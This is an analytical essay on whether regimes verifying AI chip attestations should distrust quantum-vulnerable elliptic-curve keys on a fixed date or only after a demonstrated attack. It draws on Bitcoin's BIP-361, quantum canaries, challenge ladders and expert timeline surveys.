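# When to stop trusting AI chip attestations that quantum computers could forge: fixed dates or demonstrated attacks

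## The case for distrusting old attestations on a fixed date

Many AI chips can prove to someone far away which device they are and what state their firmware is in. The chip signs a statement to that effect, called an attestation, with a private device key that its maker fixed at manufacture. The maker's own signing key, the root key, sits at the top of a chain of certificates that vouches for every device key, so a verifier who trusts the root key can check an attestation from any of the maker's chips. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips, or states that limit the chips by treaty, could use attestations to check on chips they cannot easily visit.

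Most of these signatures rely on elliptic curves, such as the standard curves P-256 and P-384, which have 256-bit and 384-bit keys. They are secure only while nobody can work out a private key from the public key that goes with it. With publicly known methods, ordinary computers would take far too long, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. The owner of such a code-breaking quantum computer could forge attestations for chips that are somewhere else or don't exist. Post-quantum signatures should resist this attack, but makers have to build the new keys into new chips.

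An export-control or treaty regime that relies on attestations therefore has to decide when to distrust the old ones, meaning to stop accepting them as evidence. It can announce a date in advance (a fixed-date rule) or wait for a specified sign that someone can break the keys (a capability trigger).

Under a fixed-date rule, a regime decides years ahead when it will stop accepting attestations that chips have signed with elliptic-curve keys, and it stops on that date whether or not anyone knows that the signatures can be forged. The argument for such a rule begins with how long it takes to replace the keys. A chip keeps the same device key for as long as it runs, and makers need years to bring out chips with a different kind of key. An attacker may need less time than those two periods combined to become able to forge signatures.

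### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician and co-founder of the security company evolutionQ, put this arithmetic into its usual form in the 2010s, with encrypted data in mind. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to move to encryption that resists quantum attack, and z the number of years until someone has a code-breaking quantum computer. There is trouble if

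x + y > z.

An organisation that completes its migration in year y sends its last vulnerable message that year and needs it to stay secret for x years, until year x + y. Anyone who recorded the message can read it from year z onwards. If z is earlier than x + y, the message is exposed for x + y − z years, and the organisation can't prevent this because someone else has the recording.

An AI chip cannot change a key that its maker fixed in the factory. This makes it different from a web server, which loses nothing when an old kind of key fails if it has already switched to a new kind. Signatures are often thought to be less urgent, with x equal to zero, because servers can switch in this way and a forger cannot use a machine that does not exist yet. Applying the inequality to attestation is therefore an inference, and it gives two of the letters new meanings. Here x is the number of years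 verifiers go on relying on a chip's fixed key, and y is the time makers and operators need to ship and deploy chips with post-quantum keys. Makers sell the last old-style chip in year y, verifiers trust it until year x + y, and a forger can sign in its name from year z.

In the adapted version, unlike Mosca's, the regime can choose to shorten x. A verifier can stop trusting a key at any time, whereas the owner of a medical record cannot decide afterwards that it needed less secrecy. Let D be the number of years until the distrust date. Forgeries are useless if D comes no later than z. D should also come no earlier than y, since otherwise there are too few chips with new keys to take over. A good date therefore lies between y and z, and exists only if the industry can migrate before the attack arrives. Makers can estimate y from their own product plans, whereas z depends on physics, money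 and secrecy. A regime can therefore set D soon after y, which leaves as much time as possible before z, without claiming to know when z is.

Storing attestations further lengthens x, the time that signatures must resist forgery. An inspector in 2034 may want to rely on a statement that a chip signed in 2029, but a forger with a quantum computer could produce a backdated forgery. To rule that out, the regime would need an independent record, made before the attack became possible, that the statement already existed.

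### A chip sold in January 2027

If, for illustration, a chip sold in January 2027 stays in service for six years, and makers and data-centre operators need three years for the change, then x + y is nine years. The last chip with an elliptic-curve device key would go on sale in January 2030.

Let z be five years for an early attack, which puts it in January 2032. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reported warnings from Microsoft and other companies that a code-breaking quantum computer could appear within about five years. Let z be twelve years for a late attack, which puts it in January 2039. That is between the ten- and fifteen-year horizons in Mosca and Piani's (2025) *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which surveyed 26 experts and reported odds of 28–49% that such a computer would appear within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Suppose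 the regime has announced 1 January 2031 as its distrust date.

| Chip | End of service | Years open to forgery with no rule, z = 5 | Years open to forgery with no rule, z = 12 | Years of accepted attestation lost to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold January 2027 | January 2033 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sold January 2030 | January 2036 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

If the attack comes early, the fixed date closes both windows a year before it. If the attack comes late, the last old chip leaves service three years before the first forgery, so the regime gives up two to five years of usable evidence per chip with no gain in security. The chips still compute after the distrust date, but the regime can no longer use their attestations to verify what they are.

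Most of the danger comes from chips that nobody has built yet. In the example, the chip from 2027 is exposed for one year and the chip from 2030 for four, so a regime gains a good deal from ending the sale of old-style chips sooner. Accepting elliptic-curve attestations until the end of 2035, the year in which US standards will disallow these algorithms, would make the cutoff too late to have any effect, because the last old chip would be retired at the same time.

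The three-year migration is the most optimistic of these assumptions. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to NIST, the US standards institute. If migration (y) took ten years, makers would sell the last old chip in January 2037, and it would serve until January 2043. Even the late attack would then leave four years of possible forgery. AI chip makers could well migrate faster, because a few companies design most of the chips and replace their products often, but NIST's figure is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on optimistic assumptions.

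### What a published date changes

The example treats y as a given, but a published date would probably shorten it. A buyer in January 2029 who knows that attestations lapse in January 2031 will see that the chip's proof will be accepted for only two more years, and will ask for a discount or a post-quantum key. Either request gives the maker a reason to bring the new design forward. Coker quotes Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads NIST's post-quantum standards project, making the more general point that it helps organisations plan if they know that after a certain date an algorithm will be disallowed, or allowed only at the user's own risk.

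*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), by a security engineer who has carried out such migrations, describes the same effect from the point of view of someone writing a hardware contract. The buyer asks a vendor to show how a device can change the algorithm it uses to check its firmware. If the change would require replacing the board, the buyer wants to know while other products are still on offer. A public notice reaches all the vendors at once, and it helps the buyer explain to the purchasing department why the requirement is in the contract. AI chips need long notice because no firmware update can change a key that the maker fixed in the silicon. A date that comes as a surprise can only leave people with chips whose attestations are no longer trusted.

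Hurst also gives a reason to set a date for dropping the old keys as well as one for introducing the new ones. A program that accepts a new root key but still trusts the old one remains open to anyone who can forge certificates under the old one. Likewise, even if a country filled its data centres with chips that sign with ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, a forger could pose as a chip model from 2026 until the verifier stopped accepting the old signatures.

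A fixed date takes effect whether or not people agree that someone can break the keys, while a capability trigger depends on that agreement. In the discussion that followed *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025), the Bitcoin developer Tadge Dryja described how people might fail to agree. Without evidence of a code-breaking machine, he wrote, some would want to disable the old signatures out of caution because nobody might ever know for sure, while others would refuse because disabling them destroys property, and the dispute could go on indefinitely. Dryja opposed the plan and took this as a reason to hope for proof. Hurst expects that by the time everyone accepts an attack as practical, people will wish they had started years earlier. Experts also interpret the same evidence differently, as Hurst and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda did in December 2026 when they drew different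 conclusions about 256-bit curves from a single advisory.

A fixed date also changes who has to act to get a delay. Suppose two states monitor each other's AI chips under a treaty, and one of them has a large stock of old chips or has secretly learned to forge their signatures. If old attestations expire only after a demonstrated attack, that state can keep them valid by disputing the evidence, asking for another technical study and withholding its vote. With a fixed date, they expire by default, and the state that wants more time must persuade the other to grant it. This is an inference from how default rules generally work. Dryja's main objection to Lopp's plan suggests a limit: the plan tied the introduction of new signatures to the removal of old ones, which would give people who wanted to keep the old ones a motive to block both. Similarly, a state that cannot delay the date later may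 refuse to agree to it at all. Still, the two states would then bargain early, before either knows which of them will have the first code-breaking machine.

### BIP-361

Bitcoin's developers have drafted the most explicit published rule of this kind. Owners spend bitcoins using elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA or the related Schnorr scheme), and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from any revealed public key. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), also known as Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 361 (BIP-361), would end reliance on these signatures in two phases. It is still a draft, and it needs a post-quantum signature scheme that a separate proposal has yet to supply.

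Phase A begins 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after the rule is activated. From then on the network rejects payments into old-style addresses, though owners can still move coins out of them into post-quantum ones. Phase B follows two years later, at a block height that everyone knows beforehand. The computers that check transactions then stop accepting an elliptic-curve signature by itself. The spender must also pass a "rescue protocol", a proof of some fact that the true owner knows and a quantum attacker does not.

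The rightful owner of a key can often prove knowledge of a secret that a quantum attacker lacks. Most cryptocurrency wallets since 2012 have derived their keys from a seed, and many do so through a step that a quantum attacker would be very unlikely to reverse. The attacker can compute the private key from the public key but not the parent secret from the private key, so the owner can still prove knowledge of the parent secret. The oldest type of address has no known secret of this kind, and hence no known rescue. Some AI chips may have such a secret. If a chip derives its device key from a deeper secret by a one-way step, a forger who recovers the device key still lacks the deeper secret, and the chip might in principle prove that it has it. This is an inference, and it would fail on any chip whose firmware cannot access the secret to compute the proof.

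Lopp and colleagues give several reasons for acting before an attack. By March 2026, owners had revealed the public keys to over 34% of all bitcoin. An attacker could compute private keys quietly and delay the thefts for weeks or months, so people would learn when the break happened only long afterwards. Nobody can know in advance whether the attacker will want money or destruction. Wallets, exchanges and miners have also historically taken years to coordinate an upgrade, so Lopp and colleagues conclude that "a clear, time-boxed pathway is the only credible defense". These reasons apply fairly well to chips, especially the risk that an attacker could hide the break. A bitcoin thief eventually has to move the coins publicly, but someone who forges attestations may never need to do anything that looks unusual.

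However, the five years run from activation, which has no set date. When Dryja complained that the plan would destroy coins in anticipation of something that might never happen, Lopp replied that the proposal was for a possible future day, and that he did not expect the community to activate post-quantum signatures until there was wide consensus that the threat was real. So even this rule starts with a collective judgement about quantum computers, and fixes only the interval afterwards. To get the full benefit of a date, a rule for AI chips would have to state the year.

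The most persistent objection to the proposal is that it confiscates coins. In the first version, of July 2025, Phase B made old signatures invalid, and anyone who had not moved their coins would lose them unless a later, optional phase let them recover the coins. Antoine Riard, another developer, called this a Pandora's box, arguing that if the community could take coins without consent for one extraordinary reason, others would find further reasons. He preferred a voluntary upgrade with plenty of education, and would accept that some old coins would be stolen. Lopp called the fear fair, but answered that a community may also legitimately protect itself against a threat. The rescue protocol in the 2026 text partly meets the objection. According to that text, the restriction will be "at most mildly confiscatory" if the protocol can cover most coins, but nobody yet knows how many it can cover.

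Distrusting a chip's attestations takes less from its owner than freezing a coin does, since the chip still works. But if an export licence or a treaty allows the chip to run only while it can prove its identity, the owner may have to accept inspections or switch it off. How fair that is depends largely on when the owner bought the chip. Someone who bought in 2025 without warning has more reason to complain than someone who buys in 2029 with the date in the contract. A regime could reduce the unfairness by adapting the two phases of BIP-361, first refusing to license new chips with old keys and later distrusting the ones in service. Every buyer would then have at least the time between those two dates before the chip's attestations were distrusted. That gap was one year in the example above. Extending it to two years, as in BIP-361, would move the distrust date to January 2032 and remove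 the margin against the early attack.

Riard also doubted the new signatures, which may turn out to have flaws of their own, and a date pushes everyone onto them. This concern applies to chips as much as to coins. Lopp answered that a known quantum algorithm already threatens the old signatures, while the weaknesses of the new ones are so far only conceivable. That answer is a little weaker than it was in 2025. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though without any practical break. A maker could hedge by giving each chip two device keys, one for each kind of signature, and a verifier could demand both signatures. NIST warns that hybrid systems add complexity and cost, but a spare key costs little compared with a chip that nobody can repair.

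### The dates governments have set

Governments have already published many dates for ordinary computer systems, and recent American revisions have mostly made them stricter. NIST published its final timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The draft was less strict. A slide in *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and Post-Quantum Cryptography* by Doroz (2025), a product manager at the chip maker NVIDIA, shows only the 2035 date for signatures at the 128-bit security level, which includes the curve P-256. The final version deprecates elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, including both P-256 and P-384, according to *NIST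 IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). For the most sensitive federal systems, the White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), goes further and requires post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order excludes national security systems, for which the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules. Otto reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In the United Kingdom, Hurst notes, the National Cyber Security Centre still points to its 2025 timetable, which says organisations with high-value data or critical systems should finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031.

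None of these rules sets a date for an export-control office or a treaty body to stop trusting a chip's attestations, and most of them set dates for adopting something new. Only NIST's 2035 date is a plain prohibition. For AI chips, the NSA's approach may be the more useful model, because it applies to purchases and therefore affects y. If a regime stopped licensing chips with elliptic-curve device keys in January 2029, a year before the makers in the example would have stopped selling them, the last old chip would retire in January 2035. An early attack would then leave three years of exposure instead of four, even without a distrust date.

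### Arbitrary dates and missed deadlines

Phasing in a deadline makes the choice of a single day matter less, which partly answers critics who say that nobody can justify one year over the next. *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) announced NIST's draft on a public mailing list, where a reader named Michael Gardiner soon raised a version of this objection. He found it odd that an algorithm could be fully acceptable a few months before it was forbidden, and asked why NIST did not deprecate all of them in 2030 or 2033. The final timetable does deprecate every key size before forbidding it, and gives lower-risk systems and older technology five years to catch up.

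Buyers, makers and verifiers also need to prepare for the same day, and almost any day within the right range will serve that purpose. The range begins when makers can deliver enough new chips, but its end is harder to set. If z is really twelve years, a distrust date in 2031 wastes years of good evidence, and better coordination does not recover it. Supporters of a date have to accept that loss in exchange for not having to guess.

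A harder problem is that federal agencies have missed this kind of deadline before. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets computers detect forged answers when they look up an internet address. The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009. They had guidance, a pilot to practise on and a deadline for submitting their plans, but almost seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without signatures. Preparations for the post-quantum dates do not look much better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 24 of them in October 2026 and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed, according to EconoTimes. NIST says that the new deadlines "leave little margin".

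But the DNSSEC deadline depended on hundreds of offices doing some work, and an agency that missed it still had a working website the next morning. Distrusting old attestations is up to the verifier, so a regime with one list of accepted root keys can delete the old entries on the appointed day, whether or not the operators are ready, much as Bitcoin's computers would begin to reject old signatures in Phase B. Such a date can slip only if the regime decides to postpone it, and a treaty can make that difficult by requiring every party to agree to an extension.

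That decision could still be tempting. If most of the chips in a country still have only their old keys on 31 December 2030, the regime must either lose the ability to monitor them or keep accepting the old keys, and operators who expect it to keep accepting them have less reason to prepare. A date is believable only if the makers can meet it and the regime can check the remaining chips in some other way, such as by inspection. A sensible choice of year also allows for some delay. In the example, a one-year delay would use up the margin against the early attack, and a two-year delay would give a forger all of 2032.

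## The case for waiting until an attack is demonstrated

Under a capability trigger, a regime keeps accepting elliptic-curve attestations until an event it named in advance shows that someone can break the keys, or soon will be able to. If that event never happens, the old attestations never expire. Someone can support this rule without believing that quantum computers are far off, by arguing that nobody knows when they will arrive and that a regime should not give up a working way of checking chips because of a forecast.

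In the earlier example, each chip lost two to five years of usable attestations because the fixed date came well before the attack. During those years, the regime would have to send inspectors or take operators at their word, even though nobody could yet forge the attestations it was rejecting. In Mosca and Piani's survey, even the highest estimate of the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer will appear within ten years is slightly below 50%.

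A rule triggered by a demonstrated attack also adjusts to the pace of progress in quantum computing. If progress stalls, the old attestations stay valid and nobody has to negotiate an extension. If progress is faster than expected, the trigger may end trust in them sooner than a fixed date would have. A regime with a 2031 cutoff, for example, would still be accepting forgeable attestations after an attack in 2029.

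People who lose from a decision may also accept it more readily if they can check the reason for it. An operator whose chips no longer count can dispute a forecast, but would struggle to dispute a valid signature from a key that nobody owns. In *Giving teeth to expected EC disabling*, the Bitcoin developer Wuille (2026) made a related argument for a new type of bitcoin address that would accept both old and new signatures. A "tripwire" would make the network stop accepting old signatures at these addresses once anyone proved able to break them. Wuille argued that this could not count as confiscation, because users would know from the start that it could happen on any day. An export licence could carry a similar clause. But a date written into the licence would give the buyer just as much notice, so this is a stronger reason to settle the rule early than to choose a trigger.

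All this depends on finding an event that comes early enough and that people can recognise.

### A hardware milestone

A regime could stop trusting old attestations once someone builds a quantum computer of a stated size. Size is usually measured in logical qubits, which are reliable qubits each made from many error-prone physical ones. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), a team led from Google, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the computing resources, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that lets anyone confirm the size of the central component without learning its design. A treaty might set its threshold at 600 logical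 qubits, half the lower of the two qubit counts.

The builder of the machine can check this directly, but outsiders can do so only if the builder lets them run test programs. A company selling computing time has reason to allow that, while a military laboratory does not.

A threshold based only on qubit count could be triggered too early, because a machine with enough logical qubits may still fail after a million operations, long before it finishes the attack. A threshold that is triggered too late is more worrying. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes how the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, another widely used kind of key, fell from tens of millions to a million, then to 100,000 by February 2026, and then to 10,000. The last two steps took about a year, so a treaty that had adopted the one-million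 figure would soon have had a threshold a hundred times too high.

Counting logical qubits avoids some of this, because the figure does not depend on how many physical qubits make up each one. It still depends on the attack program. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), a member of the Google team, described finding a way to make attacks on elliptic curves ten times more efficient without new hardware, and then meeting resistance to publishing it. A regime could let a technical panel revise the threshold, but then the panel's judgement would be the trigger.

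The milestone would also have to count attacks by slow machines. Babbush and colleagues expect superconducting computers to break a key in minutes, while machines built from neutral atoms or trapped ions run 100 to 1,000 times slower. The difference in speed matters for a bitcoin payment, which a thief must intercept within minutes, but a chip's device key stays the same for years. A forger could spend weeks breaking one root key and then use it to certify any number of chips that don't exist.

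### A solved rung on a ladder of small keys

A regime could track which keys a quantum computer can break instead of measuring the computer itself. An elliptic-curve public key is a point that the owner gets by adding a starting point to itself d times, where d is the private key. Finding d from the two points is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from 1994, solves it efficiently, and quantum computers running it should be able to break short keys before long ones.

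Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, built a ladder of twenty such problems. The rungs have 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 bits, and then rise in steps of 16 from 48 to 256. All of them use Bitcoin's curve,

y² = x³ + 7 (mod p),

and only the length of the prime p changes. The obvious way to set such a puzzle is to choose d and publish the resulting point, but then the setter knows the answer. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues started instead from the words "Quantum" and "Challenge". They put each word through a standard hash function, reduced the result modulo p, and counted upwards until they reached the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. This gives two points, P and Q. Because the number of points on each curve is prime, exactly one multiplier κ below that number satisfies P = κQ, though nobody chose it. A solver publishes κ, and anyone can check it by multiplying.

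That stops the setter from cheating, but the solver can still cheat on the lower rungs by solving them without a quantum computer. A patient person can solve the 6-bit rung by hand. For a key of b bits, the best general method on ordinary computers takes about 2^(b/2) steps, and a group using a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles solved a 112-bit case that way. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues put the practical limit near 120 bits. Even the 128-bit rung is doubtful, because people with clusters of graphics processors have found keys that they knew lay within a 129-bit range, which takes about as many steps. A cautious regime would wait for the 144-bit rung, which takes 256 times as many steps as the 128-bit rung, before treating a correct answer as proof of a quantum computer.

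The largest elliptic-curve key that anyone has claimed to break on quantum hardware so far is 15 bits long. Giancarlo Lelli made the claim using an IBM machine, and in April 2026 he won the one-bitcoin prize that Project Eleven, a company that sells tools for moving to post-quantum cryptography, had offered for the largest key broken on a quantum computer. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the researcher Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's published code with a laptop's random number generator and recovered the key after a comparable number of attempts.

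Each run of the quantum algorithm yields a candidate for the private key, d, which an ordinary computer tests against the public key. A 15-bit problem has about n = 33,000 candidates, and S random guesses include the right one with a probability of roughly 1 − e^(−S/n). About 100,000 random guesses therefore have about a 95% chance of including the key.

Gidney had declined to enter the contest for this reason. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026), he wrote that the submission would have produced the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed, and that an earlier record had the same fault. The organisers later accepted the criticism. So nobody has yet solved even the 6-bit rung in a way that needed the quantum computer. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues also wrote that no group had run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on a curve of this kind.

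A regime that used a low rung of the ladder would need auditors, who could rerun the experiment with random numbers in place of the quantum computer to confirm that it fails, and inspect the circuit for a precomputed answer. These checks make a false alarm less likely, but they can't reveal results that a laboratory keeps secret. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues call their ladder an imperfect canary because of this secrecy and because progress may come abruptly. They still consider it the best early warning that the public can maintain and audit.

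### A drained canary

A canary adds a reward and sometimes an automatic response. The research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX proposed one for Bitcoin in *Avoiding An Unnecessary Quantum Freeze* (15 April 2026), a reply to the timetable in BIP-361.

TFTC's *BitMEX's Quantum Canary* (2026), a newsletter for bitcoin owners, explains the design. The network would publish an address whose public key comes from a public procedure, much like the points on the ladder, so everyone can see that nobody holds the private key. Donors would fund a bounty with coins that either their own key or the canary's could spend. They could withdraw their coins at any time without triggering anything, but a payment signed with the canary's key would prove that someone had broken a full-size key. Rules already installed on the network's computers would then freeze all coins at risk from quantum computers.

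The proposal also has a "safety window" to deter thieves who ignore the bounty. Owners of vulnerable coins could still spend them, but the recipient would have to wait before spending them again. According to the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM, the wait could be anywhere from one block to 50,000 blocks, or about a year. If someone else claimed the bounty during that time, the waiting coins would freeze too, so a secret thief would risk losing the stolen coins. A longer window would deter more theft but inconvenience honest owners more.

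A chip regime could easily copy the first part. It would publish a P-256 key made by a public recipe and offer money to anyone who used it to sign a new, randomly chosen message from the regime. Any computer could quickly check the signature. The test would also detect a break that used new mathematics instead of a quantum computer, which a hardware milestone would miss. A false alarm is hard to imagine unless someone had tampered with the recipe. Wuille calls such a signature unequivocal proof that the old assumption no longer holds.

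The safety window would work less well for chips than for Bitcoin, which can hold a suspect coin in place. A regime could treat each attestation as provisional for a year and reinspect the chips with recent attestations if the canary were broken, but it couldn't undo a year of computing on a chip that was never at its attested location.

A full-strength canary has a more basic weakness, which is that anyone able to claim it can already forge attestations. It gives warning only if the first group to succeed is honest and some time passes before a dishonest group catches up. Supporters of the BitMEX plan expect the first group to be a company such as Google or IBM, which would gain more from a public bounty than from a theft. TFTC calls this a bet. A state that wanted to forge attestations would have good reason not to claim the canary.

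Wuille distinguishes a canary on the real curve, which sets the latest point at which people should stop using the old signatures, from one on a weaker curve, which is meant to predict the break. His tripwire is on the real curve, and he expects the network to disable the old signatures by an ordinary decision before the tripwire is triggered.

### An official finding or a forgery caught in use

A regime could also stop trusting old attestations when a designated body, such as a standards agency or a treaty's technical committee, finds that the keys are no longer safe. That body can consider intelligence reports and unpublished research as well as public results, so it might act before any of the other triggers is met. But outsiders have to trust it, because the most important evidence may be secret.

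Bitcoin developers discussed a comparable arrangement after Wuille suggested that a majority of miners, who assemble the network's blocks, might be allowed to switch off the old signatures. Boris Nagaev objected that miners could mistake a large ordinary theft for a quantum attack, and recalled software bugs that had led to thefts nobody could explain at first. Sjors Provoost doubted that miners would want the responsibility or the political pressure from both sides. Wuille replied that a false alarm would only make coins harder to spend, not destroy them. A chip regime could also recover from a false alarm by putting the old root keys back on its list, as long as operators had not already scrapped their chips.

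The most direct evidence would be a forged attestation. A verifier might notice the same device key being used to sign at two sites at once, or a maker might find a certificate it never issued. Yet a thief who copied a key by ordinary means would leave the same traces. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It’s Too Late*, a 2026 essay by a board member of Project Eleven, points out that a signature made with a quantum computer looks like any other. A regime should probably stop trusting the keys involved in either case, but it could not tell from one forgery whether to distrust other keys. This trigger can only limit the damage, because the forgery would already have happened.

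### Warning time and reaction time

A capability trigger protects a regime if

warning time ≥ reaction time.

A verifier can stop trusting the old keys in a moment, but the reaction time is longer because it lasts until the regime has another way to check the same chips.

Suppose someone publishes a solution to the 144-bit rung in January 2031, and the first usable forgery follows in January 2032, the date of the early attack in the previous example, so the warning time is twelve months. Suppose also that every chip in service already has a second, post-quantum device key, which verifiers have tested but don't yet require. Registering those keys and inspecting a sample of the chips might take six months, so the substitute would be ready in July 2031, six months before the first forgery. If the attack came in 2039 instead, the regime could rely on the old attestations for several more years.

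Now suppose the makers begin work on post-quantum chips only when the rung falls. If they and the operators need three years, as in the earlier example, the new chips are ready in January 2034. For two years the regime must either accept attestations that a rival may have forged or do without any. A large corps of inspectors could fill part of the gap, but only if the regime had trained them beforehand.

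Disputes over the evidence also use up warning time. If experts spend six months arguing about whether the solver used a quantum computer, the well-prepared regime loses its whole margin. The unprepared regime would need a trigger that fired at least three years before the first forgery. A modest hardware milestone might do that, but choosing one would require estimating how soon larger machines would follow, which is the sort of forecast that supporters of a trigger hoped to avoid.

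### The gap between 32 bits and 256 bits

Babbush and colleagues doubt that the ladder would give enough warning. They think quantum computing advances in jumps, rather than steadily like cars or conventional chips. A jump might come when engineers get error rates low enough for error correction to work, or learn to link several modules into one machine. If the leading design clears all of these obstacles before it can solve a 32-bit problem, it may need little further progress to solve a 256-bit one. They also expect the most advanced groups not to publish their attacks. They would therefore take a public 32-bit break as "a potential signal that PQC [post-quantum cryptography] adoption has already failed".

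The arithmetic supports them. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, or roughly 150 for a 32-bit key and 1,200 for a 256-bit key. The number of gates grows with about the cube of the key length, so breaking the longer key takes some 500 times as many gates as breaking the shorter one. On an ordinary computer, breaking the longer key would take 2^112 times as many steps as breaking the shorter one.

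The 256-bit machine must run 500 times as many gates as the 32-bit one, and so make fewer errors in each, but error correction can achieve this with relatively few extra qubits. In the formula that Dallaire-Demers and colleagues use, the error rate falls exponentially as engineers widen the patch of physical qubits behind each logical one. A rough calculation from these figures gives the 256-bit machine 15 to 20 times as many physical qubits as the 32-bit one. Babbush and colleagues put the larger machine at just under half a million superconducting qubits, so the smaller would have around 30,000. Google's Willow chip, from 2024, has 105. Reaching the 32-bit machine from Willow therefore takes a roughly 300-fold increase in qubits, much more than the 15- to 20-fold increase needed after that.

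Demonstrations on larger keys would give even less warning. Breaking a 144-bit key, the smallest whose solution would be convincing without an audit, takes more than half the logical qubits and nearly a fifth of the gates needed to break a 256-bit key. The Project Eleven board member concludes that an indisputable result might come only months before a full break, while Bitcoin's migration would take years. The board member discloses the company's interest in the matter, and the argument does not depend on it.

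Still, Babbush and colleagues say only that the gap *may* be short. Enlarging a machine fifteenfold could take years if each increase in size brings new faults, or months if the builder can simply add more modules. Nobody will know which until someone has built the smaller machine. A regime could also base its trigger on the jumps themselves, such as the first machine to link error-corrected modules reliably. That would give it a warning before anyone reaches the 32-bit rung, but also more false alarms.

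The better reply is to accept that the warning may be short and prepare to react faster. A 2018 proposal on an Ethereum research forum, *Cryptographic canaries and backups*, paired each vulnerable method with a safer one that would take over automatically once someone claimed a canary, which was made easier to break than the live keys so that it would fall first. One participant replied that nobody could judge how much easier it should be, and that the designers would have to be very conservative. That is true, but the choice matters less if the backup can start within weeks. With a reaction time of one month, there might be enough warning even on a pessimistic estimate of the time between the canary being broken and a live key being broken.

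For AI chips, this reply requires most of the migration to happen before an attack is demonstrated. The backup is a post-quantum device key that makers have to build into the chip. A regime can wait for a demonstrated attack before it drops the old keys, but it has to require the new ones earlier. Chips already in service with only an elliptic-curve key can never have this backup, so the regime would need inspectors on call for as long as those chips run.

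## How well the arrival of a code-breaking quantum computer can be forecast

Both kinds of rule depend on a forecast. The worked example assumed that an early attack would come in January 2032 and a late one in January 2039. One can estimate how likely those dates are by asking quantum computing experts or by comparing today's machines with the machine an attacker would need.

### The expert survey

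Since 2019, Mosca and Piani have run the longest-standing survey of these experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk. In the seventh edition, published in March 2026, each of the 26 experts estimated how likely someone is to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours, which would break an RSA-2048 key.

For each period, from 5 to 30 years ahead, the experts normally pick one of seven answers, from "extremely unlikely" (under 1%) to "extremely likely" (over 99%), rather than give a number. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) defended these coarse answers by arguing that the estimates are very uncertain anyway. They added that a risk manager should care more about a risk that grows from under 1% to a few percent than about one that rises from just under 30% to just over 30%.

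Because each answer covers a range, Mosca and Piani calculate a low average using the bottom of each expert's chosen range and a high average using the top. The table combines the values Mosca and Piani assigned in the 2024 edition with the ten-year answers from the latest edition.

| Answer | Value in the low average | Value in the high average | Experts choosing it for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
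| Over 99% | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| Over 95% | 95% | 99% | 1 |
| Over 70% | 70% | 95% | 4 |
| About 50% | 30% | 70% | 7 |
| Under 30% | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Under 5%, or under 1% | 1% or 0% | 5% or 1% | 7 |

The low average is therefore

(99 + 95 + 4 × 70 + 7 × 30 + 6 × 5) / 26 ≈ 27.5%,

plus at most 0.3 points from the seven most doubtful experts. The same sum with the high values gives between 48% and 49%. These match the published range of 28–49%. About half of the gap comes from the seven people who answered "about 50%", because each of them counts as 30% in one average and 70% in the other.

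If the experts had given exact numbers, their average would lie between the two. The range makes no allowance for the experts being wrong, so it is not a margin of error. It also doesn't show how much they disagree. Seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance below 5%, and six put it above 70%. They agree more about longer periods. The averages for fifteen years are 51% and 70%, and 92% of the experts chose "about 50%" or higher for twenty years.

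In the 2024 edition, the ten-year estimates of 32 experts averaged 19% at the low end and 34% at the high end. The low average has since risen by nine points and the high average by fifteen. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant who reviewed the new edition, gives the 2024 low average for ten years as 14%, but that is the 2024 high average for five years.

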